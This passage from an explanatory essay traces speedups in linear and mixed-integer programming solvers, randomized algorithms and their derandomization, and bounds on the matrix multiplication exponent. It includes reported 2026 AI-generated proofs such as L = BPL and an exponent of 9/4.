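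Most releases brought modest gains, but two brought much larger ones. A gain of nearly 5.5-fold in 1994 came from the mature dual simplex method, and a gain of more than tenfold in 1998 came from a systematic effort to add about thirty years of published ideas that commercial programs had not used. In the 1980s, two research teams had modified commercial solvers to use some of these ideas and shown that they worked, but the companies had not adopted them. If AI systems can implement and test published ideas cheaply, they might produce similar gains wherever commercial software lags behind research.

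However, multiplying the results of successive comparisons is a questionable way to get a total, because the set of problems changes at each step. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly on 1,734 problems and found an average speedup of 67.9-fold. This figure may be much too low, because a comparison that stops a program at a time limit does not measure how much longer it would have run. On a similar test set, the 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems within the limit, compared with 67 percent for the 2007 version. The two methods' totals for the same pair of programs differ by a factor of more than 400.

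*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) also points out that the person who designed and ran the benchmark headed Gurobi, a solver company, and had an incentive to show large gains. Bixby co-founded both CPLEX and Gurobi.

### From 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues, some of whom also worked for a solver company, tried to avoid several of these problems. For each problem, they compared the fastest of three solvers from around 2001 with the fastest of up to five from around 2020, running them all on the same modern computer. To measure the hardware gain separately, they ran one old program on a Pentium III and on the modern machine, where it was about 20 times faster.

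Better algorithms made solving linear programs about nine times faster on average, based on 56 problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. They made solving mixed-integer programs about fifty times faster, based on 105 such problems. With hardware gains included, the total speedups were about 180-fold and 1,000-fold, respectively.

These averages leave out the problems that only the new solvers could handle. In one standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even with a full day on the modern computer, whereas the new ones solved those problems in 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues decline to turn this into a speedup because the result would depend on the time limit. On the same collection, counting each failure as finishing exactly at the limit gives a 37-fold speedup with a one-hour limit and a 335-fold speedup with a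 24-hour limit. Adding a penalty for failures could raise the figure to 8,125.

Their fiftyfold gain also looks small beside Bixby's figures for Gurobi, whose releases between 2009 and 2015 made it 38.6 times faster on mixed-integer problems. The choice of problems probably explains part of the difference. The 2001 solvers could already solve every problem included in the fiftyfold average, while developers concentrate on problems their solvers can't yet solve.

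Progress on ordinary linear programs slowed. Bixby saw no significant improvement in the algorithms between 2004 and about 2015, then a threefold gain for simplex on large models by 2022. Koch and colleagues also found that each new idea was helping a smaller share of problems.

### Solvers for graphics processors

In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies also use to train neural networks. GPUs work best on tables with few zeros, but the tables in linear programs are mostly zeros. Some newer solvers use first-order methods, which suit GPUs better because they avoid solving large systems of equations. In the workshop example, such a method starts with a guess at the plan and the price of an hour's work. It increases the output of any product that earns more than its hours cost, and cuts the output of any that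 earns less. It raises the price if the plan needs more than 25 hours, and lowers it if the plan needs fewer. With suitably small adjustments, the plan settles at 25 stools and the price at $100 an hour, which is the solution of the dual.

Each round of a first-order method requires little more than multiplying the table of constraints by a list of numbers, which a GPU can split among thousands of small processors, but these methods need many rounds to reach high accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists better use of GPUs, following a 2021 paper by David Applegate and colleagues, as one reason solvers are still improving.

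For mixed-integer problems, though, a solver usually needs an exact corner as a starting point for the next problem in its search. Barrier methods already need an extra step to convert their answer into a corner. Bixby explains that this step is essentially a simplex calculation, which programmers have found very hard to divide among processors. It takes up a growing share of the time as the rest of the calculation gets faster. The same step would limit the benefit of a GPU solver for anyone who needs a corner.

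### Why simplex is fast

In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng gave an influential explanation of why the simplex method is fast. They proved that a version of it takes a polynomial number of moves on average when small random errors are added to the numbers in a linear program. Bad cases like Klee and Minty's depend on exact numbers, and real data is seldom so precise. *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) reports that theorists have shown the leading approach to the method cannot be improved.

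Real solvers also make small changes to the limits on purpose, to avoid getting stuck. The simplex researcher Sophie Huiberts and colleagues proved that the method runs in polynomial time with such changes, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes two AI-generated results, released by OpenAI on 24 November 2026, that settled the main open questions in the theory. One proves that the number of edges separating the two most distant corners of a region can grow faster than any polynomial, so no rule for choosing edges can guarantee a polynomial number of moves. But Huiberts says the smallest such region in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and expects little practical effect because real solvers don't keep strictly to exact corners.

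The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. For the ellipsoid method, the guaranteed number also grows with the number of digits in the data. Whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists was still an open question in February 2026, when *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) described a possible route to an answer. Most commercial solvers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so removing the dependence on digits does not by itself make them faster.

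### Many small gains

The measurements are easier to compare as yearly rates.

| Gain from algorithms alone | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning model (Bixby) | 1988–2003 | 43,500-fold | 104% |
| Linear programs (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300-fold | 66% |
| Mixed-integer, successive versions (Bixby) | 1991–2007 | 29,500-fold | 90% |
| Mixed-integer, first and last versions (Lodi) | 1991–2007 | 68-fold | 30% |
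| Linear programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 12% |
| Mixed-integer (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 22% |

Most of the total speedup came from many small gains that multiplied. In Bixby's mixed-integer test, the two largest steps account for a factor of about 55. The other nine account for a factor of about 540, an average of roughly twofold each. The tenfold gain of 1998 equals 3.6 years of progress at that test's average rate, well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. That gain also came from many separate ideas combined in a single release.

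But the pace of improvement changed abruptly. The basic simplex programs had barely changed between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, so a forecaster in 1985 who extended that trend would have missed sixteen years of growth at 66 percent a year. Karmarkar's paper helped start this faster growth, partly by giving simplex developers a competitor.

Averages also hide jumps on individual problems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* attributes some of the smoothness in the solver record to averaging over many problems of varying difficulty. According to Koch and colleagues, a typical mixed-integer problem goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of a better algorithm, and solvers then get steadily faster at it until it is easy. A company with one important problem could therefore wait years for any answer and then get one from a new solver release, in a year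 when solvers only doubled in speed on average.

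## Randomized algorithms

A randomized algorithm makes some of its choices by chance. Suppose a program needs to find any number in the larger half of a list of a million. Without randomness, it must check about half the list to be certain of finding one. A randomized program can pick 40 entries at random and return the largest. It fails only if all 40 come from the smaller half, which happens about once in a trillion runs, and each extra pick halves that chance.

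The chance of failure depends only on the program's random picks, so it is the same for every list, including one that somebody has arranged to make the program fail. Some randomized algorithms never give a wrong answer, and only their running time varies. For example, if quicksort picks its dividing entries at random, it is fast on average for any list of distinct entries, including the sorted lists that can otherwise slow it down.

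### Testing whether a number is prime

Encryption software needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long. The school method for testing whether a number is prime is to divide it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. For a 2,048-bit number (617 digits), that takes up to 10^308 divisions.

A theorem of Pierre de Fermat gives a much faster test. If n is prime and a is any number from 1 to n − 1, then dividing a^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. A computer can find this remainder by repeated squaring, which takes about 2,048 squarings for a 2,048-bit number. Any other remainder proves that n is composite, or not prime. But some composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, pass for every a that shares no factor with them.

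The Miller–Rabin test detects these numbers by using a second fact about primes. If n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. One round of the test has four steps.

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. This gives n − 1 = 2^s × d, where d is odd.
2. Choose a at random from 1 to n − 1, and find the remainder when n divides a^d.
3. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round.
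4. Otherwise, square the remainder up to s − 1 times, dividing by n each time. If n − 1 appears, n passes. If it never appears, n is composite.

For 561, n − 1 is 560 = 2^4 × 35. If a is 2, then 2^35 leaves a remainder of 263 when divided by 561, and squaring repeatedly gives remainders of 166, 67 and 1. Because 67 is neither 1 nor 560 but its square leaves a remainder of 1, 561 can't be prime.

Michael Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the possible values of a let an odd composite number pass. For 561, only 10 of the 560 values do. Each round picks a new a, so the chance that a composite number survives 40 rounds is at most 4^−40, or about 8 in 10^25. The chance that a number which passes is composite also depends on how common primes are. About one in 1,400 numbers of 2,048 bits is prime, so a randomly chosen number of that size that passes has at most about a 10^−21 chance of being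 composite.

The guarantee depends on how many rounds a program runs. In 2018 Martin Albrecht and colleagues constructed 2,048-bit composite numbers that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, accepted as prime with probability 1/16. OpenSSL ran only two rounds by default on numbers of that size, which is enough for numbers chosen at random but not for numbers chosen by an attacker. It now runs at least 64.

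### From Solovay and Strassen to a deterministic test

Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen published the first widely known randomized primality test in 1977. A composite number passes each round with probability at most one half. Gary Miller had already published a deterministic test, which tries every integer up to a fixed limit instead of making random choices. The proof that these integers are enough assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an unproven statement about the distribution of primes. Michael Rabin removed this assumption by replacing Miller's fixed list with random choices.

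Adoption of the Solovay–Strassen test took about a year. The 1978 paper that introduced RSA encryption, which needs large primes, recommended it. But the practical speedup was smaller than the asymptotic one. Fermat's test takes about as long as a Miller–Rabin round and rarely errs on random numbers, so anyone with a computer could already have found probable primes. Randomization added a bound on the error for every input.

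In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deterministic polynomial-time primality test that doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. It uses the fact that the coefficients of (x + 1)^n, except the two ends, are all multiples of n exactly when n is prime. For n = 5 the coefficients are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and the middle four are multiples of 5. For n = 4 they are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and 6 is not a multiple of 4. Because a large n gives too many coefficients to list, the test compares only the remainders after division by x^r − 1, for a fairly small r, and repeats this with x + a in place of x + 1 for several values of a.

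A later version takes about (log n)^6 steps, which is about 7 × 10^19 for a 2,048-bit number, ignoring constant factors. Forty rounds of Miller–Rabin take about 3 × 10^11 steps, even with schoolbook multiplication. Software therefore still uses Miller–Rabin, often after trying small divisors and sometimes alongside a second quick test. People who need a proof that a number is prime usually use an elliptic-curve method that makes random choices but never gives a wrong answer.

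Miller's original test no longer depends on an assumption either. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that two independently written proof checkers accepted the full proof. Eric Bach had shown that, under this hypothesis, trying every a up to 2(ln n)² is enough, where ln is the natural logarithm, so Miller's test is now asymptotically faster than the 2002 one. For a 2,048-bit number, it still takes about 4 million rounds instead of the randomized test's 40, or 100,000 times the work, to remove a risk of error much smaller than the risk of a hardware fault.

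### Minimum cuts by random contraction

A minimum cut is the smallest set of links whose removal splits a network in two. In 1993 David Karger published a very short algorithm for finding one. It picks a link at random, merges the two points that the link joins, and deletes any links that now connect a point to itself. It repeats these steps until only two points remain, then returns the links between them.

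To see why this works, suppose the network has n points and its smallest cut has c links. Every point has at least c links, because removing all of a point's links cuts it off. The network therefore has at least nc/2 links, and a random pick hits that smallest cut with a probability of at most 2/n. After one merger the bound is 2/(n − 1), and so on. The chance that the cut survives to the end is at least

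(1 − 2/n) × (1 − 2/(n−1)) × … × (1 − 2/3) = 2/(n(n − 1)).

For 100 points, one run has at least a 1 in 4,950 chance of finding the minimum cut. A single run will probably fail, but if we make 100,000 runs and keep the smallest cut, the chance of missing the minimum is at most about 2 in a billion. The true success rate is often higher than the bound. For two triangles joined by a single link, the bound is 1 in 15, while the true rate is 13 in 35.

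Each run takes about n² steps, so the whole procedure takes more than n⁴, which is slower than deterministic methods that take about n³ on networks with many links. Karger and Clifford Stein fixed this by noticing that early mergers rarely destroy the minimum cut. Shrinking the network to about 0.7n points preserves the cut with a probability of about one half. Their version does these early mergers once, continues from there with two independent runs, and splits each run in two again at every later stage. It takes about n²(log n)³ steps.

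For 1,000 points, (log n)³ is also about 1,000, so the new method has no advantage even if constant factors are ignored. For a million points, the advantage is a factor of about 126. In 1996 Karger published another randomized method, whose running time is nearly proportional to the number of links.

### The volume of a convex body

A convex body is a solid shape without dents, like the region of allowed plans in a linear program. One way to estimate its volume is to put it in a box, pick random points in the box and measure the share that land inside the body. This fails in many dimensions because almost every point misses. A ball, for example, fills 0.25 percent of the smallest box around it in 10 dimensions and about one part in 40 million in 20 dimensions.

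In the 1980s György Elekes, and then Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, proved that deterministic methods can't solve the problem efficiently if they can only get information about the body by testing whether particular points are inside it. With a polynomial number of tests, such a method's estimate can be wrong by a factor that grows at least exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan found a randomized polynomial-time method for estimating the volume of a convex body in 1989. It starts with a small ball inside the body and calculates the ball's volume from a formula. It then takes a series of larger balls, each with twice the volume of the one before, and compares the parts of the body inside successive balls. Because a convex body has no dents, each part has at most twice the volume of the previous part. If 60 percent of random points in one part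 also lie in the previous part, the volume has grown by a factor of about 1/0.6. Multiplying the first ball's volume by all these factors gives an estimate of the body's volume.

To pick a random point in such a shape, the method covers the body with a grid of tiny cubes and moves at random between neighbouring cubes, staying put when a move would leave the body. After enough steps, the walk is about equally likely to be in any cube. Physicists had used such random walks since 1953. The new part was a proof that a polynomial number of steps is enough, because a body without dents has no narrow neck where the walk could get stuck.

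The 1989 method had a proven bound of about d^23 steps in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, a computer making a billion steps a second would need about 3 million years to take that many. Researchers reduced the exponent to 16 by 1990, 7 by 1993, 5 by 1997, 4 by 2003 and about 3 by 2021. For 100 dimensions, the bound fell by a factor of about 10^40 in 32 years, or about 18-fold a year, far more than any gain in linear programming. But nobody could have run the 1989 method at that size, so no user saw a gain like this. In 2016 Ben Cousins and Santosh Vempala reported a program that could handle a few hundred dimensions on ordinary computers. It stops each random walk when a statistical check suggests it has run long enough, so it lacks the proven guarantee.

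### How the technique spread

Researchers applied randomization to these problems one at a time. Tony Hoare used random picks in quicksort in 1961. Rabin's first paper on randomized algorithms, in 1976, applied them to testing primes and finding the closest pair in a set of points. A method for checking whether two points in a network are connected, using very little memory, followed in 1979. Researchers found fast parallel algorithms for matching in the 1980s, and randomized algorithms for computing volume in 1989 and finding minimum cuts in 1993. They also used randomization to design many approximation algorithms, which find a nearly best answer.

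Randomized algorithms took decades to spread, largely because each problem needs its own proof that random choices rarely make the algorithm fail. Rabin counted the values of a that let a composite number pass his primality test, Karger counted links in a graph, and Dyer, Frieze and Kannan analysed a random walk. None of these arguments proves the other two results.

Improving a component that several algorithms share can improve all of them. *Dynamic Connectivity, Minimum Spanning Tree, and 2-Edge Connectivity* (Meierhans, Probst Gutenberg and Yeh, 2026) gives fast randomized algorithms for tracking three properties of a network as links are added and removed. All three algorithms use randomness only to divide the network into well-connected pieces, so a deterministic method for that step would make all three deterministic.

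Random sampling is another shared component, because the technique of multiplying ratios also works for counting. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda used it to estimate the number of ways to pair off the members of two groups when only some pairs are allowed. The version with a single group, where any two members might be allowed to pair, remained unsolved for 25 years. OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics in October 2026 included a polynomial-time randomized algorithm for it, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, also lists a method for sampling and counting tables of numbers with given row and column totals. If AI systems can try one technique on many problems in parallel, gains that used to be spread over decades could arrive together.

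The individual gains might still be small. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) describes a randomized algorithm that finds the shortest routes from one point to all others in a network of two-way links. With n points and m links, it takes about m + n log log log n steps on average and always gives exact answers. The standard form of Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm takes about m + n log n steps. For a million points and five million links, Dijkstra's algorithm takes about 3.5 times as many steps as the randomized one, ignoring constant factors.

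### Removing the randomness

For many of these problems, researchers have since found deterministic algorithms that are asymptotically about as good as the randomized ones. It usually took them 25 years or more.

| Problem | Randomized | Deterministic | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primality in polynomial time | 1977 | 2002 | 25 |
| Network connectivity in very little memory | 1979 | 2005 | 26 |
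| Matching two groups, fast in parallel | 1980s | 2026 | about 40 |
| Minimum spanning tree in linear time | 1995 | 2026 | 31 |
| Minimum cut in nearly linear time | 1996 | 2024 | 28 |

*Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the matching result, which removes the randomness from a 1980s algorithm that splits the work among many processors. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. The new deterministic method for finding one came mainly from an OpenAI model, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The best earlier deterministic method was slower than linear time by a factor of at most about 4 for any real network, so the new result settled an old question without saving much time.

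A more general question is whether randomness is ever necessary. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve with working memory proportional to log n, enough for a few counters and positions in the input. BPL is the class that a randomized algorithm can solve with that much memory and an error probability of at most one third. The 1979 connectivity method is one such randomized algorithm, which moves through the network at random and stores only its current position and the number of steps taken.

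William Hoza's *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation* reports that researchers generally believed L = BPL, meaning that removing randomness from an algorithm increases its memory use by at most a constant factor. Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026) list the steps towards a proof in *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs*. In 1983, deterministic algorithms needed about (log n)² memory. Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou reduced this to (log n)^1.5 in 1999, and Hoza divided that by √(log log n) in 2021. OpenAI's October 2026 release reached log n, which proves L = BPL. OpenAI soon added a computer-checked version of the proof, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026).

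For an input of a million symbols, these four formulas give about 400, 89, 43 and 20 bits, ignoring constant factors. At this size, 43 years of progress saved about 380 bits, less than the memory needed to store a short sentence. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the truth of L = BPL "was never in serious doubt", so the proof mostly confirmed what researchers already expected.

The proof covers every problem in BPL at once, and others have already extended it. A machine with so little memory can't store its coin tosses, so being able to reread them might make it more powerful. Cheng and colleagues proved that reading each toss a fixed number of times adds no power. Together with OpenAI's result, this means that machines that can reread their tosses in this way can't solve any problem outside L.

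In practice, L = BPL changes very little. Computers already replace coin tosses with numbers that a formula generates from a short starting value, called a seed, and randomized algorithms normally work well with these. Theorists use a similar idea to remove randomness. In the early 1990s Noam Nisan found a generator that works for every problem in BPL, with a seed of about (log n)² bits. Running the algorithm with every seed and taking the majority answer makes it deterministic, but for an input of a million symbols that would take around 2^400 runs. Later methods need far fewer runs, but a deterministic algorithm that uses little memory can still be much slower than the randomized one it replaces.

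Under the corresponding conjecture about time, P = BPP, any yes-or-no problem with a polynomial-time randomized algorithm also has a polynomial-time deterministic one. L = BPL does not settle this conjecture. P = BPP would not contradict the result about volumes, because the conjecture concerns algorithms that can read a full description of their input. An algorithm that can only test whether points are inside a body would still need randomness to estimate its volume efficiently.

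## Matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication, and very little of it is linear programming or primality testing. A much faster way to multiply matrices would therefore be the most direct route from a classical algorithm to cheaper AI.

A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the weights form a matrix. During training, the computer processes many tokens (short pieces of text) at once. Their lists form the rows of a second matrix, so applying the layer means multiplying the two matrices. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, uses lists of 16,384 numbers. If a layer turns 16,384 such lists into new lists of the same length, the school method needs 16,384³ multiplications, or about 4.4 trillion. Applying a simple function to every result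 takes about 268 million steps.

### Seven products instead of eight

Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The school method multiplies each row of the first by each column of the second. The product has ae + bg and af + bh in its top row and ce + dg and cf + dh in its bottom row, which takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

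- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the product is then p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ and p₃ + p₅, and the bottom row is p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. For example, if the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which matches 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

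Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the letters can also stand for blocks. We can cut a large matrix into four quarters and apply the same formulas to the quarters, because Strassen's formulas never swap the order of two factors. (For matrices, unlike numbers, AB and BA usually differ.) Each of the seven block products is a smaller matrix multiplication, which we can split in the same way. If M(n) is the number of multiplications for matrices with n rows and columns, then

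M(n) = 7M(n/2), with M(1) = 1.

When n is a power of two, this gives M(n) = 7^(log n) = n^(log 7), or about n^2.807. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) presents this as the starting point for all later methods. Most of them also begin with a small case. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who has helped set several records for the exponent, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that a person would struggle to look at a 100-by-100 matrix and think of the best algorithm, but that a fast method for small matrices also gives one for large matrices.

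### Strassen's method on real machines

For n = 16,384, the school method needs about 6.5 times as many multiplications as Strassen's. But Strassen's formulas use 18 additions and subtractions where the school method uses four. If we count these too, the school method takes about 8.8 trillion operations, and Strassen's takes 4.7 trillion if we keep splitting down to single numbers. Stopping at blocks with about eight rows and finishing with the school method reduces the total to 2.7 trillion, 3.3 times less than the school method alone.

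Moving data also takes time. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022, can perform up to about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and move about 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory. At those speeds, the school method takes about 8.9 milliseconds. One round of Strassen's method saves an eighth of that, or 1.1 milliseconds. But doing its 18 block additions separately means moving about 7 billion bytes, which takes 2.2 milliseconds. Programmers can avoid some of this data movement by combining the additions with the multiplications, but one round still can't save more than an eighth of the time.

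Strassen's method also increases rounding errors, because it adds entries before multiplying them and subtracts large numbers afterwards. That is a disadvantage for neural networks, which already use numbers with few digits. Software for exact arithmetic has no rounding errors, and some of it switches to Strassen's method for large matrices.

### From 2.81 to 2.371

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number for which two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations as n grows. It can't be less than 2, since the product has n² entries to compute. The table shows how the best known upper bound on ω fell. The last column gives the reduction in multiplications compared with the school method for n = 16,384 if every constant factor were 1.

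| Year | Found by | Exponent | Saving at n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 6.5-fold |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.780 | 8.5-fold |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 103-fold |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 | 430-fold |
| Early 2026 | Refinements of the 1990 method | 2.371177 | 447-fold |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 1,340-fold |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 1,450-fold |

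The constant factors are enormous for every method from Coppersmith and Winograd's onward. Their method starts with a formula that computes several small products at once, but the products are not independent of each other. It combines many copies of the formula, then sets many of the inputs to zero until the remaining products are independent. This wastes part of the work. The wasted share becomes negligible only when the number of copies is huge, and the size of the matrices grows exponentially with that number, so these algorithms are galactic. Even if the constant factors are ignored, the 36 years of refinements after 1990 would have saved only about 4 percent of the multiplications at n = 16,384.

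Some researchers have returned to the older ideas to look for smaller algorithms. *Simultaneous Matrix Multiplication by Tensor Contraction Aggregation* (Solomonik and Bläser, 2026) gives explicit methods of moderate size that multiply several pairs of matrices at once. The methods have better exponents than Strassen's, though nowhere near the record, and Solomonik and Bläser say they have "potential practical value".

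### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

In 2022 DeepMind's AI system AlphaTensor searched for better formulas for multiplying small matrices by treating the search as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table that records which pairs of entries contribute to which entry of the product. Each move subtracts a pattern that one multiplication can produce, and the goal is to clear the board in as few moves as possible. Clearing the board for two-by-two matrices in seven moves gives a method that uses as few multiplications as Strassen's.

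For four-by-four matrices, the school method takes 64 multiplications and two rounds of Strassen's method take 49. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, so it is no use for ordinary neural networks. AlphaTensor also found a method that ran faster than a standard routine for matrices with 8,192 rows on one Nvidia processor, though some of that gain may have come from weaknesses in the routine.

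Lifeboat Foundation's *DeepMind breaks 50-year math record using AI* reports that two researchers in Linz beat one of AlphaTensor's records within a week. They reduced the number of steps for multiplying five-by-five matrices modulo 2 from 96 to 95. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022) describes further advances by mathematicians inspired by the system's results.

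In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Abraham Waksman had found a method with 46 in 1970, so news reports were not quite right to call AlphaEvolve's method the first improvement since 1969. But unlike AlphaEvolve's method, Waksman's relies on xy being equal to yx, so it fails when the entries are themselves matrices and can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

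Applied repeatedly, the method with 48 multiplications has an exponent of about 2.79. For n = 16,384, it takes seven rounds and uses 13 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. However, multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so the original version would need more multiplications than Strassen's method on the real-valued matrices in a neural network. The exponent was also much higher than the one Schönhage had reached in 1981. AlphaEvolve improved small, explicit formulas, where progress had been slow.

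### The upper bound of 9/4

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published two bounds on the exponent itself in autumn 2026, 2.258 in late September and 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Both came from an unexpected source, the multiplication of polynomials.

The school method for multiplying two polynomials, one with a coefficients and the other with b, takes a × b multiplications. We can instead evaluate both at a + b − 1 points, multiply the values at each point, and work out the coefficients from the results, which takes only a + b − 1 multiplications. Polynomial and matrix multiplication share a simplest case, multiplying a single number by a list of numbers. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) explain that we can build matrix products of every shape by combining such cases,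 so savings on polynomials can carry over to matrices.

The main trick is to compute several polynomial products with fewer multiplications. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a version that is easy to follow. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of four others, P₁ to P₄, all in a variable z. We only multiply A by three combinations:

P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and P₃ − zP₄.

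We then multiply the second result by z and the third by z², which only shifts their coefficients, and add up all three. The terms in the middle cancel, leaving AP₁ − z³AP₄. If AP₁ has at most three coefficients, it doesn't overlap with z³AP₄, so we can read it off. Subtracting AP₁ from the first result gives AP₂, and continuing this way gives all four products from three multiplications.

This alone saves nothing overall, because each combination is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials. But with more polynomials, a gap opens up between the first and last terms of the sum. OpenAI's construction uses this gap for the middle coefficients of another product. In Pass's generalization, c multiplications give c + 1 full products and one partial product, or c + 2 in all, and repeating the trick with more variables multiplies the gain. With c = 10 and twenty variables, 10^20 multiplications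 give 12^20 products, a 38-fold gain before allowing for the extra length of the polynomials. Pass turns this into a formula of Strassen's type, with an exponent as close as we like to

1.5 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

The numerator comes from the extra length and the denominator from the two extra products. With c = 10, the exponent is about 2.367, already lower than the record from before September. With c = 100, it is about 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 1.5 × 3/2 = 9/4.

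The method isn't practical because a single step in this example handles about 4 × 10^21 products, and the exponent comes close to the formula's value only with many variables and many repetitions. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic".

OpenAI's own proof used a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s, and it did not construct an algorithm. The theory assigns a value to every computation of this kind. Combining two computations adds their values, a computation can't have a higher value than another that can do its job, and m separate multiplications have a value of log₂ m. Many ways of assigning values satisfy these rules, and Strassen proved that ω is the highest value that any of them gives to multiplying two-by-two matrices. Since seven multiplications are enough, that value is at most log₂ 7, or about 2.807. OpenAI proved that it is at most 9/4. *What the Machine Invented* (2026),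 a review of the October release, notes that the argument takes 13 pages and gives "no competitive finite matrix size". OpenAI also formalized the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

Other researchers quickly found their own proofs of the bound. On 22 October, Amanov and colleagues extended it from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules for adding, multiplying and dividing. Shpilka (2026) followed on 27 October with *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass followed on 30 October with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, replaced the price systems with a tool that Coppersmith and Winograd had introduced, and *Semidirect sums of tensors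 and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) gave another proof. None of these proofs went below 9/4. Amanov and colleagues showed that no combination of OpenAI's ingredients could do so, but left open whether a different method could.

### The lower bound

Many researchers expected the exponent to be 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021). But nobody had much evidence either way. The best lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², showed only that an algorithm needs a constant multiple of n² multiplications, so they did not rule out an exponent of 2.

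On 24 November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. The proof constructs a system of weights that assigns 9/4 to two-by-two multiplication. Matrix multiplication involves three tables, two for the inputs and one for the output, and three indices: the row, the column and the index we sum over. Each index appears in two of the tables. The proof places the tables at points in a space and sets the weight of each index to the distance between the two tables that contain it.

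The simplest arrangement puts two tables at one end of a line of length 1 and the third at the other end. The distances are 0, 1 and 1, so the total value is 2, which is the old lower bound. OpenAI's arrangement is a tripod with arms of length 1 and a table at the tip of each. Any two tips are 2 apart, so the total is 6. The rules require two separate multiplications to have a value of 1, but *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) explains that their value in this space is 8/3. Dividing every value by 8/3 to satisfy the rule reduces the total from 6 to 9/4.

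The hard part, which takes up most of the paper's 111 pages, is proving that no algorithm can beat these figures. In Maier's outline of the argument, an algorithm that beat 9/4 by a fixed margin could repeatedly shrink certain networks of small components that test whether all the words in a list are different. Companion papers prove that such networks can't shrink below a certain size, so the algorithm can't exist.

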